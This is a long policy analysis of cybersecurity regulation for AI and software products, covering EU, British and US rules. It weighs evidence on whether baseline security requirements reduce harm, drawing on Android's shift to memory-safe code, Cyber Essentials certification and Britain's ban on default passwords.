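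A high-risk AI system that is also a product under the Cyber Resilience Act needs to meet only one set of security rules. If it satisfies that Act's essential requirements, and the manufacturer's formal declaration demonstrates this, the law treats it as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act. The manufacturer must still show that the system is accurate and robust. Legislators wrote this link between the two laws into the Cyber Resilience Act in 2024, and the Omnibus repeated it in the AI Act to make it easier to find.

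The link works in one direction only, since compliance with Article 15 does not satisfy the Cyber Resilience Act. The link also does not help providers of high-risk systems that run purely online, who must meet Article 15 directly. Because the essential requirements were written for products in general, a manufacturer could treat an AI system as ordinary software in its risk assessment. Legislators anticipated this and, in the preamble to the Cyber Resilience Act, asked manufacturers to consider data poisoning and similar attacks.

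### Compensation under the Product Liability Directive

Both acts rely on public authorities to find offenders and fine them, while the revised Product Liability Directive lets injured people sue. The directive applies to products that go on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product even when the customer uses it online, so it covers some services that the Cyber Resilience Act leaves out.

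A claimant must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but need not show that the manufacturer was careless. A court can presume a defect if the product did not meet mandatory safety requirements, so a breach of the Cyber Resilience Act may help a claimant. A manufacturer can also be liable when a product is defective because the manufacturer failed to supply security updates. It cannot reduce its liability by pointing out that a hacker also contributed to the damage.

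Anderson's cash machine example suggests that such a rule could matter more than fines, because the company that can fix the product would bear the loss. But only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property or the destruction or corruption of private data. A business that loses a week's work to a break-in has to rely on its contract, so the rule doesn't change who bears most losses from insecure business software. Free software supplied outside any commercial activity is exempt, although a manufacturer that uses it in a product is liable for that product.

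### Britain and the United States

Neither Britain nor the United States has a general law like the Cyber Resilience Act. Britain's AI code remains voluntary. The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which the government introduced in November 2025, would extend existing duties to data centres and to companies that manage other firms' computer systems, but it would not set requirements for AI models. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three proposals in the US Congress: the FRONTIER Act, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act. They would let the government block dangerous models at the frontier of AI, so they would probably have little effect on a small contractor adapting an open-weight model.

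### The insurer under European law

Suppose the insurer and its suppliers are in the EU, the year is 2029, and the contractor has just delivered the claims assistant. For insurance, the AI Act's high-risk list covers only risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, not claims handling. Articles 15 and 25 therefore do not apply, even though the assistant can close a customer's claim. DLA Piper uses an insurance claims tool to illustrate the new supplier contracts, but this insurer would have to ask for such a contract without the AI Act requiring it.

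| Party | Main duties | What the rules leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Model maker | A copyright policy and a public summary of training data | Whether model weights count as software under the Cyber Resilience Act, and whether the maker profits from the model |
| Public hub | None to check models or warn those who downloaded them | Who should issue the warning |
| Contractor | As manufacturer, to assess risks, check components, supply an SBOM and handle vulnerabilities | How thoroughly to check a downloaded model |
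| Cloud provider | To secure its own service under NIS2 | The safety of a model that its customer chose |
| Insurer | To manage its technology suppliers under DORA, the EU's law on digital resilience in finance | How much access the assistant should have |

The contractor's position has changed most. Previously, it could finish the job and leave. As a manufacturer, it must now deal with vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as the insurer is likely to use the assistant if that is shorter. If the hub withdraws the model, the insurer can go to the contractor for help.

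The contractor could avoid most of this by running the assistant itself and giving the insurer a web login, since it would then be supplying a service. The insurer would face the same risk from a malicious email, but the contractor would have fewer legal duties. The insurer would have to restore the lost protection through its contract.

None of these rules applies to the hub in any useful way. Under the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble, merely hosting software on an open repository does not count as supplying it on the market. The hub might be the steward of a project it actively supports, but hardly of two million models posted by strangers. Other laws may require it to protect its own servers and remove illegal content. But if someone finds a trigger in a model, none of the rules described here requires the hub to trace and warn the people who have already downloaded it. EN 304 223 does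 not require this either.

Lawmakers have good reason to fill this gap carefully, because a duty to inspect every upload could force free repositories such as PyPI, which other developers build on, to close. A duty to notify known downloaders about a confirmed threat would cost much less, at least for a hub whose users have accounts.

These laws also do little for a customer whose claim the assistant wrongly closes. The Product Liability Directive does not compensate purely financial losses like hers, so she would have to complain to the insurer under ordinary insurance law.

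### Industry's objections

Much of industry's criticism concerns timing and overlap with other laws. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a European Parliament briefing written before the Omnibus passed, reports that telecommunications companies wanted the high-risk rules to start a full year after the standards were ready. Small businesses also wanted standards and official guidance first. In March 2026, several business groups warned that the AI Act might conflict with product safety laws that already applied to their members.

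The complaint about timing was fair, because a small company cannot easily work out what "appropriate" cybersecurity means without a standard, and paying a consultant to guess is wasteful. But consumer and civil society groups feared that simplification would become a way to weaken the rules. BEUC, the European consumer organisation, objected to the delay itself. If a law takes effect only when standards are ready, and industry helps to write them, companies that dislike the law have a reason to work slowly. The fixed dates remove that reason, provided legislators do not move them again.

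The figures on cost are weak. The Commission originally put the AI Act's maximum cost at €10,000 per company, and later admitted that several of its estimates could be too low. It expected changes to the high-risk timetable to save businesses between €68 million and €204 million. It did not do a separate impact assessment of the Omnibus, so there is no matching estimate of what the delay might cost people harmed by insecure systems in the meantime.

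Software companies had a more specific worry about the Cyber Resilience Act. The act borrows its framework from laws on physical products, which usually stay the same after they leave the factory, while software may change every week. *Developing guidelines for the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024), from the technology trade association DIGITALEUROPE, accepted that the act could make Europe more resilient but asked for guidance on how product law applies to software. The Commission has since answered many of these questions, but its guidance is not legally binding and came less than seven weeks before manufacturers had to start reporting.

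Dozens of security specialists criticized the reporting duty in an open letter in October 2023. They feared that governments would accumulate details of unrepaired flaws, and that spies or thieves would steal them. Legislators kept the 24-hour deadline but asked for only general information about the flaw in the first few days. National teams can also delay passing on a report when the security risk justifies it. These safeguards reduce the danger but don't remove it, because attackers can learn where to look from even a general description. But a flaw has to be reported only once attackers are already using it, and at that point the product's users have more to lose if it goes unreported.

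## The case for tailored assurance and existing practice

On 23 January 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew a 2022 rule that required federal agencies to obtain a signed attestation from a software producer before using its product. OMB's memorandum, M-26-05, told each agency to decide for itself what assurance it needed. The EU was meanwhile preparing to apply one set of security requirements to almost every connected product, a much broader measure than the US rule, which covered only the government's own suppliers.

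Supporters of tailored assurance think buyers should ask for evidence in proportion to the damage a product could do in their particular setting. They also think most of what suppliers should do is already documented, so a new list of requirements for all suppliers would add more cost than security.

### What federal suppliers had to sign

The attestation rule was a response to break-ins such as the one at SolarWinds, an American company. In December 2020, investigators found that attackers had got into the system SolarWinds used to build Orion, a program for managing large computer networks. The attackers had added malicious code to Orion's updates, which SolarWinds then signed as genuine. Up to 18,000 customers, including several federal departments, installed the updates. They were exposed because they had followed the usual advice to keep their software up to date.

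CISA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2023), an official notice, lists SolarWinds among the attacks that led President Biden to sign an executive order on cybersecurity in May 2021. The order told the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to describe secure development practices, and OMB to make agencies buy only from producers who followed them. OMB did so in September 2022 with memorandum M-22-18, OMB's *Enhancing the Security of the Software Supply Chain*. On the form that CISA eventually produced, a company attested that it:

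- developed and built its software in secure environments
- made a good-faith effort to keep its source code and outside components trustworthy
- kept records of where the code and components came from
- checked for vulnerabilities before every release, and let outsiders report them

The company could submit either the form, signed by its chief executive or a designated employee, or an independent assessment. A company that could not attest to one of the practices had to explain what it did instead and submit a plan to correct the shortfall.

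In a second memorandum, issued in June 2023, OMB made the producer of the finished product responsible for the attestation because that producer is "best positioned to ensure its security". This reasoning is close to Lord and Zabierek's. OMB exempted free software that an agency downloaded for itself.

### What M-26-05 changed

| Subject | Rule of 2022, as amended in 2023 | M-26-05 |
|---|---|---|
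| Attestation | Agency must obtain one | Agency may ask for one |
| SBOM | Agency may ask for one | Agency may require one by contract; for a cloud service, it should cover the live system |
| Inventory | Agency must list the software that the rule covers | Agency must list all its software and hardware |
| Hardware | Outside the rule, apart from built-in software | Agency must have a policy for checking its security |
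| Producer that cannot attest | Must submit a plan, or the agency must ask OMB for more time | Agency decides |

OMB's director, Vought (2026), gives three reasons for the change in *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security*. He writes that the old rule imposed "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes" that put compliance ahead of real investment in security. He adds that the rule distracted agencies from developing requirements suited to their own needs and did not address insecure hardware.

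Agency heads remain responsible for the security of whatever runs on their networks. They must still assess the risks and check their suppliers' security, and they need written policies for doing so. But Vought sets no deadline for these policies and does not say who will review them. Lawyers at Covington point out on the firm's blog, Inside Government Contracts, that the memorandum also doesn't define "software", so it may be narrower in scope than the old rule.

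Vought offers no figures, and no example of an agency that neglected real security because it was busy collecting forms.

### Whether the attestations were only paperwork

The best evidence for Vought's complaint comes from the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation (PBGC), a federal agency that protects the private pensions of about 31 million Americans. The PBGC Office of Inspector General's *PBGC’s Software Self-Attestation Efforts Need Improvement* (2025) examined the agency's handling of attestations for critical software. These attestations were due by June 2024. In December 2024, PBGC's inventory listed 75 critical products, 22 attestations were still outstanding, and nine others had arrived late.

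The auditors found 26 attestations on file but could not work out how many of the 75 products had one, because the inventory did not reliably record a product's name, version or producer. They counted a form as complete if it described the product and had a signature, a date and the right attachments. Their criteria did not cover whether the company did what the form said, so PBGC could have met them with a complete form for every product, even if the companies that signed were careless about security.

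Nextgov's *NASA SEWP director echoes concerns over looming deadlines for software providers* (2023) reported critics' objections that some agencies had not yet learned how to use attestations and SBOMs to protect their systems.

The same audit also counts against M-26-05. An agency that does not know which products it is running cannot match its demands to its risks, and PBGC officials told the auditors that they initially lacked the resources to manage the inventory. Under M-26-05, the same people have to design a risk assessment, which is harder than collecting a standard form.

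An attestation can also improve security before anyone files it, if a company changes its practices so that it can sign honestly. CISA estimated in 2023 that 16,688 producers would submit forms and that 14,105 of them, about 85 per cent, would have to write a plan for practices they could not attest to. If many of them had carried out their plans, the rule would have served its purpose. Vought does not say how many did, so "unproven" may only mean that nobody measured the result.

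The form might not have prevented another attack like SolarWinds. After public comments, CISA added the words "to the best of my knowledge" to the statement that companies signed. A company that didn't know it had intruders in its build system could sign that in good faith, although following the practices on the form would have given it a better chance of finding them.

### Whether fixed lists go out of date

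OMB issued M-22-18 eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. The practices on the form apply to an AI company's ordinary code, but they do not mention model weights, data poisoning or prompt injection.

The government was also slow. Biden signed the order in May 2021, CISA released the final form in March 2024, and the first attestations were due that June, more than three years after the order. The form alone took almost a year to finalize after the first draft, because American law requires public comment and official clearance before the government asks thousands of companies for information. A list that takes this long to change cannot keep up with attacks on AI systems.

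But the practices on the form are still worth following. If LiteLLM had checked the security scanner in its build system before running it, the attack of March 2026 would probably have failed. Least privilege has been sound advice since 1975. Basic practices like these change slowly, while instructions for testing a particular kind of model might be out of date within a few months. This is a reason to keep a compulsory list short and general and to put the rest in guidance.

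The old rule also left more room for tailoring than Vought suggests. CISA (2024) let producers attach an addendum to the form to show that they met an agency's own requirements. The NIST guidance behind the rule already recommended a "risk-based approach". But each extra attestation requirement needed separate clearance from OMB, which must have discouraged agencies from adding any. OMB could have made that clearance easier while keeping the common minimum.

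Tailored requirements also go out of date. Terms that an agency writes into a five-year contract may be outdated by the second year, and every agency has to notice this for itself. Tech Policy Press' *What AI Policy Can Learn From Cyber*, an essay by two people who have worked with engineers in government and industry, says that people who build AI "want clear rules, not endless ambiguity". It favours rules that can adapt over rules that arrive late. The essay is based on its authors' experience, and companies that would prefer no rule may be less likely to tell them so.

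The American Fintech Council's *Joint Trade Association Letter on AI-Driven Cybersecurity Risk* welcomes the Trump administration's plan to streamline cybersecurity regulation but also asks for a new framework specifically for the risks that AI has accelerated.

### What the forms cost, and who paid

CISA's first estimate of the burden covered only suppliers to its parent department. *CISA Seeks Comments on New Security Attestation for Software Procurements*, an alert by the law firm Wiley, puts it at 2,689 new forms a year. The later estimate, for the whole government, was 3 hours and 20 minutes for a first submission and a total cost of about $13.3 million, or roughly $800 for each of the 16,688 producers. Writing plans for missing practices accounted for nearly half of the hours.

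A fixed cost is a greater burden on a small company than on a large one, but $800 is unlikely to keep anyone out of the federal market. The estimate does not include the cost of adopting the practices. A five-person company might need weeks to set up a separate build system and a way to handle reports from outsiders. That is a real expense, but it pays for security rather than compliance paperwork, so it does not support Vought's complaint.

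Volunteers who gave their software away did not have to sign an attestation. The requirement could still affect them, because a company that has to vouch for its components has a reason to send questions to the people who wrote them. For maintainers like PHP's, who already deal with many invalid reports, answering questionnaires would take time away from fixing the software. OMB limited this problem by asking only the producer of the finished product for an attestation.

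The cost objection is therefore weak against the American attestation. It is stronger against the Cyber Resilience Act or the 72 provisions of the ETSI baseline, which require much more than a signature.

### The Electronic Frontier Foundation's view

In September 2026, the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital rights group, wrote that long-standing practices such as stronger sandboxing and monitoring could have prevented or reduced the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident (Hoffman-Andrews, Noble and Daly, 2026, *EFF to Lawmakers*). EFF wants any new law to address risks that incidents have already demonstrated, and to close gaps in existing law that let AI companies take unreasonable risks with the public's security.

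In November, *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* (McKinney and Python, 2026) extended the argument to other incidents, including a breach of the Australian healthcare system's website. McKinney and Python say some of the world's largest technology companies skipped basic precautions while testing AI systems on internet-connected machines. The companies monitored these tests poorly, so they detected most of the breaches long afterwards.

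EFF is not asking for AI companies to be left alone. It has also opposed attempts in Washington to override state AI laws, arguing that this would favour "a few, deep-pocketed companies looking to set their own rules".

The evidence supports EFF's diagnosis better than it supports a narrow law. If companies with ample money and expertise ignored well-known precautions, publishing good practice was not enough, and a legislator could reasonably conclude that the precautions should be compulsory. EFF's wish to stop "unreasonable risks" could even have that effect, since a court deciding what was reasonable would probably look at what competent companies already do.

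The incidents also show a limit of leaving assurance to buyers. Hugging Face and the Australian health system were bystanders to other companies' tests, so questioning suppliers would not have protected them. M-26-05 relies on the customer's judgement and does not protect people who never bought the product.

Existing practice covers some AI risks better than others. Engineers have known for decades how to isolate a test machine, but nobody has a reliable way to find a hidden trigger in a model or to stop prompt injection completely. A law that covered only the gaps in existing practice would need someone to identify them. One possible gap is that model hubs have no duty to warn downloaders.

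OpenAI, the company at the centre of the best-known incident, has asked for broader rules than EFF has. Its *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* urges governments to require model developers, companies that run models for others, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. This resembles the role-based view, but "secure" could mean almost anything without a list of minimum duties. A company of OpenAI's size would also find such rules easier to follow than a small competitor.

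### The White House accord

Eight months after M-26-05, the same administration obtained common security commitments from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general). *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the companies as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, though the White House's later statements name SpaceX in place of xAI.

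Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* quotes the four layers of control that each company promised:

1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and how they behave, and that keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that makes sure the controls work and that someone fixes any problems.
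3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board that receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors.

The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the White House published some after a meeting with the companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim" to have the board committee meet by the same day. There is no stated deadline for the auditors to finish.

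This is a baseline requirement in form, because every company in a given role accepts the same minimum duties by the same dates. It is stricter than M-22-18 in one respect, since these companies must let an outsider examine their controls, whereas federal suppliers could sign their own attestations.

The accord is weaker in other respects. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The signatories called the accord "morally binding", but they face no penalty for breaking it. The standards are "internal", which suggests that each company writes its own, so six companies could meet the January deadline with six different minimums.

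Supporters of tailored assurance can consistently accept the accord, because it applies to a handful of companies whose systems could do great harm and for whom an audit costs little. That narrow scope also means the accord does nothing for most of the supply chain. The insurer's contractor is not a signatory, and the audit reports go to the companies' own boards. None of the four layers includes a commitment to give information to customers who build on the models.

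The accord might still become a legal requirement, since Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering giving it legal force. But *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on the day of the signing, the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies instead of regulating them.

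### More questionnaires, and buyers who cannot insist

Tailoring may give suppliers more paperwork than the rule it replaced. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* warns that companies can no longer rely on a single federal framework and will have to follow each agency's requirements separately. Under the old rule, a company selling one product to ten agencies could spend 3 hours and 20 minutes on one form and file it in CISA's online repository for all of them. If each agency now sends its own questionnaire that takes as long, the company will spend more than 33 hours. Large suppliers have staff for this, so the burden falls hardest on the small firms that tailoring was supposed to help.

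This may not happen soon. Wiley's *OMB Rescinds Secure Software Development Mandate in Favor of a Risk-Based Approach* (2026) predicts that many agencies will keep using the common form for now, and that some will ask for less where the software or its use matters less. Asking for less is sensible for a program that books meeting rooms, but it is harder to defend if an agency does so because, like PBGC, it lacks the staff to ask for more.

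Bargaining power is a more serious problem, because a big AI company can send a buyer like the insurer a standard brochure or not reply at all. PBGC could not get all its attestations even with the backing of a government-wide rule.

A common rule for federal suppliers helped such buyers indirectly. Companies often sell the same product to the government and to other customers, so a producer that secured its build system to sign the federal form also protected the insurer, at no charge. An agency that sets requirements based only on its own risks has no reason to consider the insurer.

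Tailoring still has a clear advantage when the danger depends on how a product is used, as with the insurer's assistant. But that supports adding requirements to a common minimum, as the old form allowed. The government could also restore the minimum through federal purchasing rules. The council that writes those rules had begun drafting a standard software security rule for contractors under Biden's 2021 order, and according to Wiley, that rulemaking was still open when OMB withdrew the attestation requirement.

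## Do minimum security requirements reduce harm?

When Vought withdrew the American attestation rule, he called its requirements "unproven". The same objection applies to EN 304 223, which is a year old, and to the Cyber Resilience Act, whose main duties have not started. Supporters of both expect minimum requirements to prevent break-ins, but supporters of tailored assurance doubt that a uniform list prevents enough of them to justify its cost.

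There is good evidence that some security methods work, but much weaker evidence that requiring them reduces harm. A rule can achieve little even when the method it requires works well, because companies may ignore the rule, comply only on paper, or have been using the method already.

### What attackers exploit

CISA's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities lists flaws that the agency has confirmed attackers have used. *Vulnerability Review: Fiscal Years 2024 and 2025*, which CISA published in August 2026, matched the catalogue against a standard list of weakness types and tied 41.5 per cent of the entries to weaknesses that the industry has understood for years.

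Press reports disagree about what the 41.5 per cent refers to. *CISA warns of persistent software flaws in exploits* (Lagonsin, 2026) applies it to weaknesses that experts called "unforgivable" nearly two decades ago. *CISA review makes the case for eliminating vulnerability classes* (Help Net Security, 2026) and *What CISA's FY2024-2025 Vulnerability Review Means for Runtime Security* (Gale, 2026) apply it to "stubborn weaknesses". Both report, as a separate finding, that three of today's ten most common weakness types would have counted as "unforgivable" in 2007. Lagonsin seems to have merged the two findings.

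MITRE publishes an annual list of the 25 most dangerous software weaknesses. MITRE's *Stubborn Weaknesses in the CWE Top 25* (2023) uses "stubborn" for the 15 that appeared on every list from 2019 to 2023. They include SQL injection and using memory after it has been freed.

The share of harm that secure design could prevent may be higher or lower than 41.5 per cent. The catalogue counts flaws rather than victims, so a flaw that attackers used against one company counts as much as one they used against thousands. Some of the 15 weaknesses are also too broad for any single design change to remove. "Improper input validation", for example, covers almost any failure to check what a program receives. Other preventable weaknesses are not among the 15, such as letting anyone use a critical function without logging in.

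The catalogue is also incomplete. Gale, whose employer sells security software, notes that CISA added 245 flaws in 2025, while the security company VulnCheck found evidence that attackers had exploited 884. VulnCheck (2026) usually had its evidence earlier than CISA did, sometimes by years.

MITRE's *2025 CWE Top 10 KEV Weaknesses List Insights* (2026) ranks the weaknesses behind 182 recent entries in the catalogue. Command injection, in which an attacker gets a server to run operating system commands, ranks first, followed by two memory errors. SQL injection ranks second on the general list of dangerous weaknesses but is not in this top ten. MITRE warns that some attacks are harder to detect than others, which could distort the ranking. Still, three of the ten are memory errors, so a producer that eliminated them would remove flaws that attackers use.

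Deployers contribute to the harm too. CISA also blames poor patching and products that no longer receive support in its announcement of the review, reproduced in NASCUS's *Recent Cybersecurity Alerts/Updates*. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports Verizon's finding that organisations had completely fixed only about a quarter of the catalogued flaws that scans had detected.

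### Android's move to memory-safe languages

The best evidence for removing a whole vulnerability class comes from Android. From about 2019, Google wrote more and more of Android's new code in memory-safe languages and left most of the old C and C++ in place. Researchers can therefore compare Android before and after the change.

According to Google's *Eliminating Memory Safety Vulnerabilities at the Source* (2024), memory errors fell from 76 per cent of Android's vulnerabilities to 24 per cent in six years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reported that the share had dropped below 20 per cent for the first time, compared with an industry norm of about 70 per cent. The number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 in 2024 (The Hacker News, 2025), so the smaller share is not merely the result of an increase in other flaws.

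Google did this without rewriting the old code. Programmers gradually find and fix the flaws in code that stays in use, so new code has the most flaws. A company can therefore get much of the benefit by changing only how it writes new code, which partly answers the objection that removing memory errors means rewriting millions of lines.

Vander Stoep also compares the languages directly. Google had found one potential memory vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, and fixed it before release. That is 0.2 per million lines, compared with about 1,000 per million in Android's C and C++ over the years. One flaw is a tiny sample, but even six would make the rate 1.2 per million, still about 800 times lower. The Rust code is newer, though, so people have had less time to find its flaws.

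Rust, the safer language, didn't slow Google's programmers down. Rust changes spent about 25 per cent less time in review than C++ changes, and Google had to undo medium and large Rust changes about a quarter as often. Google can afford to train its staff, so a small company might not see the same benefits, at least at first.

Memory errors fell sharply as a share of Android's flaws, and the change of programming language is the most likely cause. There is no comparable system without the change to serve as a control, and Google added other defences in the same years. But if Google had simply become more careful in general, other kinds of flaw should have fallen as well, and the share of memory errors would have stayed about the same.

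Android still has many vulnerabilities. Its November 2026 update fixed 216, including one that could let an attacker run code on a phone without the owner doing anything, according to The Hacker News' *Google Issues Patches for Critical Android Flaw That Could Allow RCE* (2026). Better searching may explain part of that number. VulnCheck (2026) reports that the Apache Software Foundation, which maintains widely used free software, has published over 170 per cent more vulnerabilities as AI tools help researchers find them. A rise in known flaws in 2026 is therefore poor evidence that products have got worse.

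No law required Google to do this. The Android figures show that the method works for a company that owns its code and wants to change it, but they don't show what would happen if a regulator required it of a company that didn't own its code or didn't want to change it.

### What the pledge's signatories changed

CISA's pledge might have provided evidence about less exceptional companies, but each signatory chose its own measure of progress, so nobody can combine the results.

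Amazon Web Services, one of the first signatories, published one of the clearer results. It reported that more than 750,000 root users, the accounts with complete control over a customer's cloud services, turned on multi-factor authentication between April and October 2024. This was a worthwhile improvement, but Amazon didn't say how many root users still lacked multi-factor authentication, and the figure doesn't measure break-ins.

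The pledge probably didn't cause the change either. Amazon had announced in October 2023, seven months before the pledge existed, that it would require multi-factor authentication for its most powerful accounts. Customers could have turned this protection on years earlier, so the example is better evidence for secure defaults than for pledges.

Counts of exploited flaws do not show whether the pledge has reduced harm. KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026) found that CISA had added 22 flaws in Cisco products to its catalogue by late November, up from 7 in 2025. Cisco signed the pledge in 2024, but many of those flaws may be in code it wrote long before, and attackers may have taken more interest in its products. A fair test would compare signatories with similar companies that did not sign, tracking one class of vulnerability over several years. There seems to be no such study. Help Net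 Security concludes that voluntary pledges have "underdelivered", and points out that CISA's review does not examine why.

### How a useless certificate can look effective

Even a good comparison between signatories and other companies would be subject to selection bias, because careful companies are more likely to sign. An invented example shows how large this bias can be.

Suppose there are 1,000 firms, half careful and half careless. Each year, 2 per cent of the careful firms and 10 per cent of the careless ones suffer a break-in. A new security certificate has no effect on these rates. Most careful firms get the certificate because they already meet its requirements, but few careless firms get it.

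| | Careful firms | Careless firms | Break-ins | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the certificate | 400 | 50 | 8 + 5 = 13 | 13 of 450, or 2.9% |
| Without it | 100 | 450 | 2 + 45 = 47 | 47 of 550, or 8.5% |

The certificate's promoters could truthfully advertise that certified firms have 66 per cent fewer break-ins per firm. But if a law required all 1,000 firms to get certified, there would still be 60 break-ins a year.

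Selection can also hide a benefit. If the certificate in the example instead halved the risk for careless firms and did nothing for careful ones, a voluntary scheme would prevent only two or three break-ins a year, because just 50 careless firms take part. A legal requirement would prevent 25 of the 60. Supporters of a legal baseline have something like this in mind when they say that voluntary schemes miss the suppliers who most need to improve. Their argument is sound if careless firms do the work once the law requires it, and don't just buy the certificate.

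### Cyber Essentials

The British government's Cyber Essentials scheme is the security baseline with the most evidence behind it. It certifies organisations that use computers, so it is closer to a baseline for deployers than for software producers. Since 2014 it has required five basic controls: firewalls, secure settings, limits on user access, protection against malware and prompt updates. Certified organisations must install fixes for the most serious flaws within 14 days. For the ordinary certificate, they complete a questionnaire that an assessor reviews. Cyber Essentials Plus adds an external technical test.

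In 2015, researchers at Lancaster University, led by Jose Such, took 200 vulnerabilities that an attacker could exploit over the internet with widely available tools and worked out how the attacks would affect small-business networks with and without the controls. The controls blocked or reduced nearly all of the attacks. The researchers assumed that each business had applied the controls properly, so the result is evidence of how well the controls work under that condition. A real business may pass the assessment and add an unprotected computer a month later.

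The government often cites the finding that organisations with the controls in place make 92 per cent fewer cyber insurance claims than those without them. Only a few per cent of British businesses hold a certificate, so those that do are unusual, and selection bias must account for some of the difference.

Sorting alone probably can't explain the whole 92 per cent difference in claims. In the invented example, careless firms were five times as likely as careful ones to suffer a break-in, so sorting alone could produce at most an 80 per cent difference, and only if every certified firm was careful and every other firm careless. A 92 per cent difference would require careless firms to be at least 12.5 times as likely to claim. That gap seems too large to come from carefulness alone, so the controls probably prevent some claims.

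But the two groups may differ in other ways. Small British organisations that certify receive a basic insurance policy with the certificate. Some may forget they have it and never claim, and it may cover less than the policies other companies choose to buy. A study that matched organisations by size, industry and type of policy would be much more convincing than the percentage alone.

St. James's Place, a British wealth management company, required the more than 2,800 small firms in its partner network to obtain Cyber Essentials Plus, and then reported about 80 per cent fewer security incidents. Careless firms had to take part along with careful ones, so the fall can't be explained by careful firms choosing to get certified.

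St. James's Place had no comparison group, however, and it counted the incidents itself. A company may also impose such a rule after an unusually bad year, when incidents would have fallen anyway. Even so, this is one of the few results about a requirement and not only a method. It also supports part of the case for tailored assurance, since a buyer imposed the requirement without legislation. But the buyer had enough power over its partners to insist, and the insurer in the invented example does not have that power over a large AI company.

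### A deadline for federal agencies

The United States introduced a compulsory baseline for patching in 2021, when CISA ordered civilian federal agencies to fix every flaw in its catalogue by a set date. The order doesn't bind private companies, so researchers can compare the two groups. In 2024 the security ratings company Bitsight scanned networks from outside and found that federal agencies met the deadlines considerably more often than other organisations.

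The order probably made a difference, particularly because CISA monitors the agencies and can see which are late. But agencies and companies differ in many ways besides the order, and prompt patching is only a step towards fewer break-ins. Lagonsin reports that operators of critical infrastructure have also become faster at fixing the listed flaws, though they still miss CISA's recommended deadlines. Most of them do not have to follow the order, so some of the improvement may come from CISA publishing a short list of what to fix first, which it could do without compelling anyone.

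### Britain's ban on default passwords

On 29 April 2024, Britain began to enforce minimum security rules for connected consumer devices such as cameras and smart speakers. Each device must come with a unique password or require its owner to set one. The manufacturer must also give the public a way to report flaws and state how long it will supply security updates. The maximum fine is £10 million or 4 per cent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

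The password rule guards against programs like Mirai, which in 2016 took over as many as 600,000 devices by trying about 60 common combinations of factory username and password. Its operators used the devices to knock websites offline. A device with a unique password would have resisted the takeover.

Compliance with the password rule is easy to check. An inspector can buy two cameras of the same model and see whether one password opens both. Few provisions of EN 304 223 allow such a simple test. No one seems to have published a count of how many devices on sale in Britain passed the password test before and after the law.

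The best figures on compliance concern the duty to accept reports of flaws. In yearly surveys for the IoT Security Foundation, an industry body, the consultancy Copper Horse found that the share of device manufacturers with a public way to report flaws rose from about one in ten in 2018 to just over a quarter in 2022. All of that increase came before the law took effect, so comparing only 2018 with 2025 would overstate the law's effect. Some manufacturers may have been preparing for rules the government had already announced, and others may have improved for their own reasons. The 2022 figure also suggests that most manufacturers would not have complied unless forced to.

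Measuring the effect on harm is harder. The law could be working well even if British homes don't have visibly fewer infected devices than homes in other countries. It covers new sales, and a camera from 2019 may stay in use for a decade. Manufacturers also tend to sell the same model everywhere, so a British rule can protect buyers in other countries. And other places have their own rules. California has had a similar password law since 2020, and the EU has required better protection in wireless devices since August 2025.

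### The first months of European reporting

Reporting under the Cyber Resilience Act began only twelve weeks ago. Even complete figures could not yet show whether the act reduces harm, because its essential requirements do not apply until December 2027. An early rise in reports would also be hard to interpret, since manufacturers previously had no duty to report and are still learning how.

KBY Technologies counted 324 additions to CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws in 2026 up to 27 November, 45 per cent more than it counted for 2025. AI tools may account for some of the increase. If the rise continues, exploited flaws could become more common after 2027 even if the act prevents many of them. A simple before-and-after comparison would then make the act look harmful.

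The act exempts products already on the market but still requires manufacturers to report exploited flaws in them, which allows a better comparison. Researchers could compare old and new products from the same manufacturer in the same year, which would remove most differences in how careful manufacturers are. Newer products would still have had less time to attract attackers, so researchers would need to compare them with older ones at the same age. ENISA, which receives the reports, would have to let researchers see the figures for individual products.

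### What would answer the question for AI

This evidence is all about ordinary software, devices and office networks. Some of it should apply to AI, since an AI system is mostly ordinary computing. An insurer that installs updates promptly is better protected whether or not it runs a language model. But nobody has measured whether organisations that follow EN 304 223 suffer fewer attacks on their AI systems, and the parts of the standard specific to AI are the least tested. The Android result also depended on a compiler that rejects unsafe code, and no tool does the same for prompt injection.

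A randomised trial could answer the question, because chance would decide who adopts the baseline and careful firms would end up equally often in each group. A government could recruit 600 organisations that are about to deploy an AI assistant, and divide them at random into three groups of 200:

- The first group carries on as usual, and gets free help with the baseline a year later.
- The second receives the standard, the implementation guide and free advice, then declares for itself whether it conforms.
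- The third receives the same help and knows that an inspector will check.

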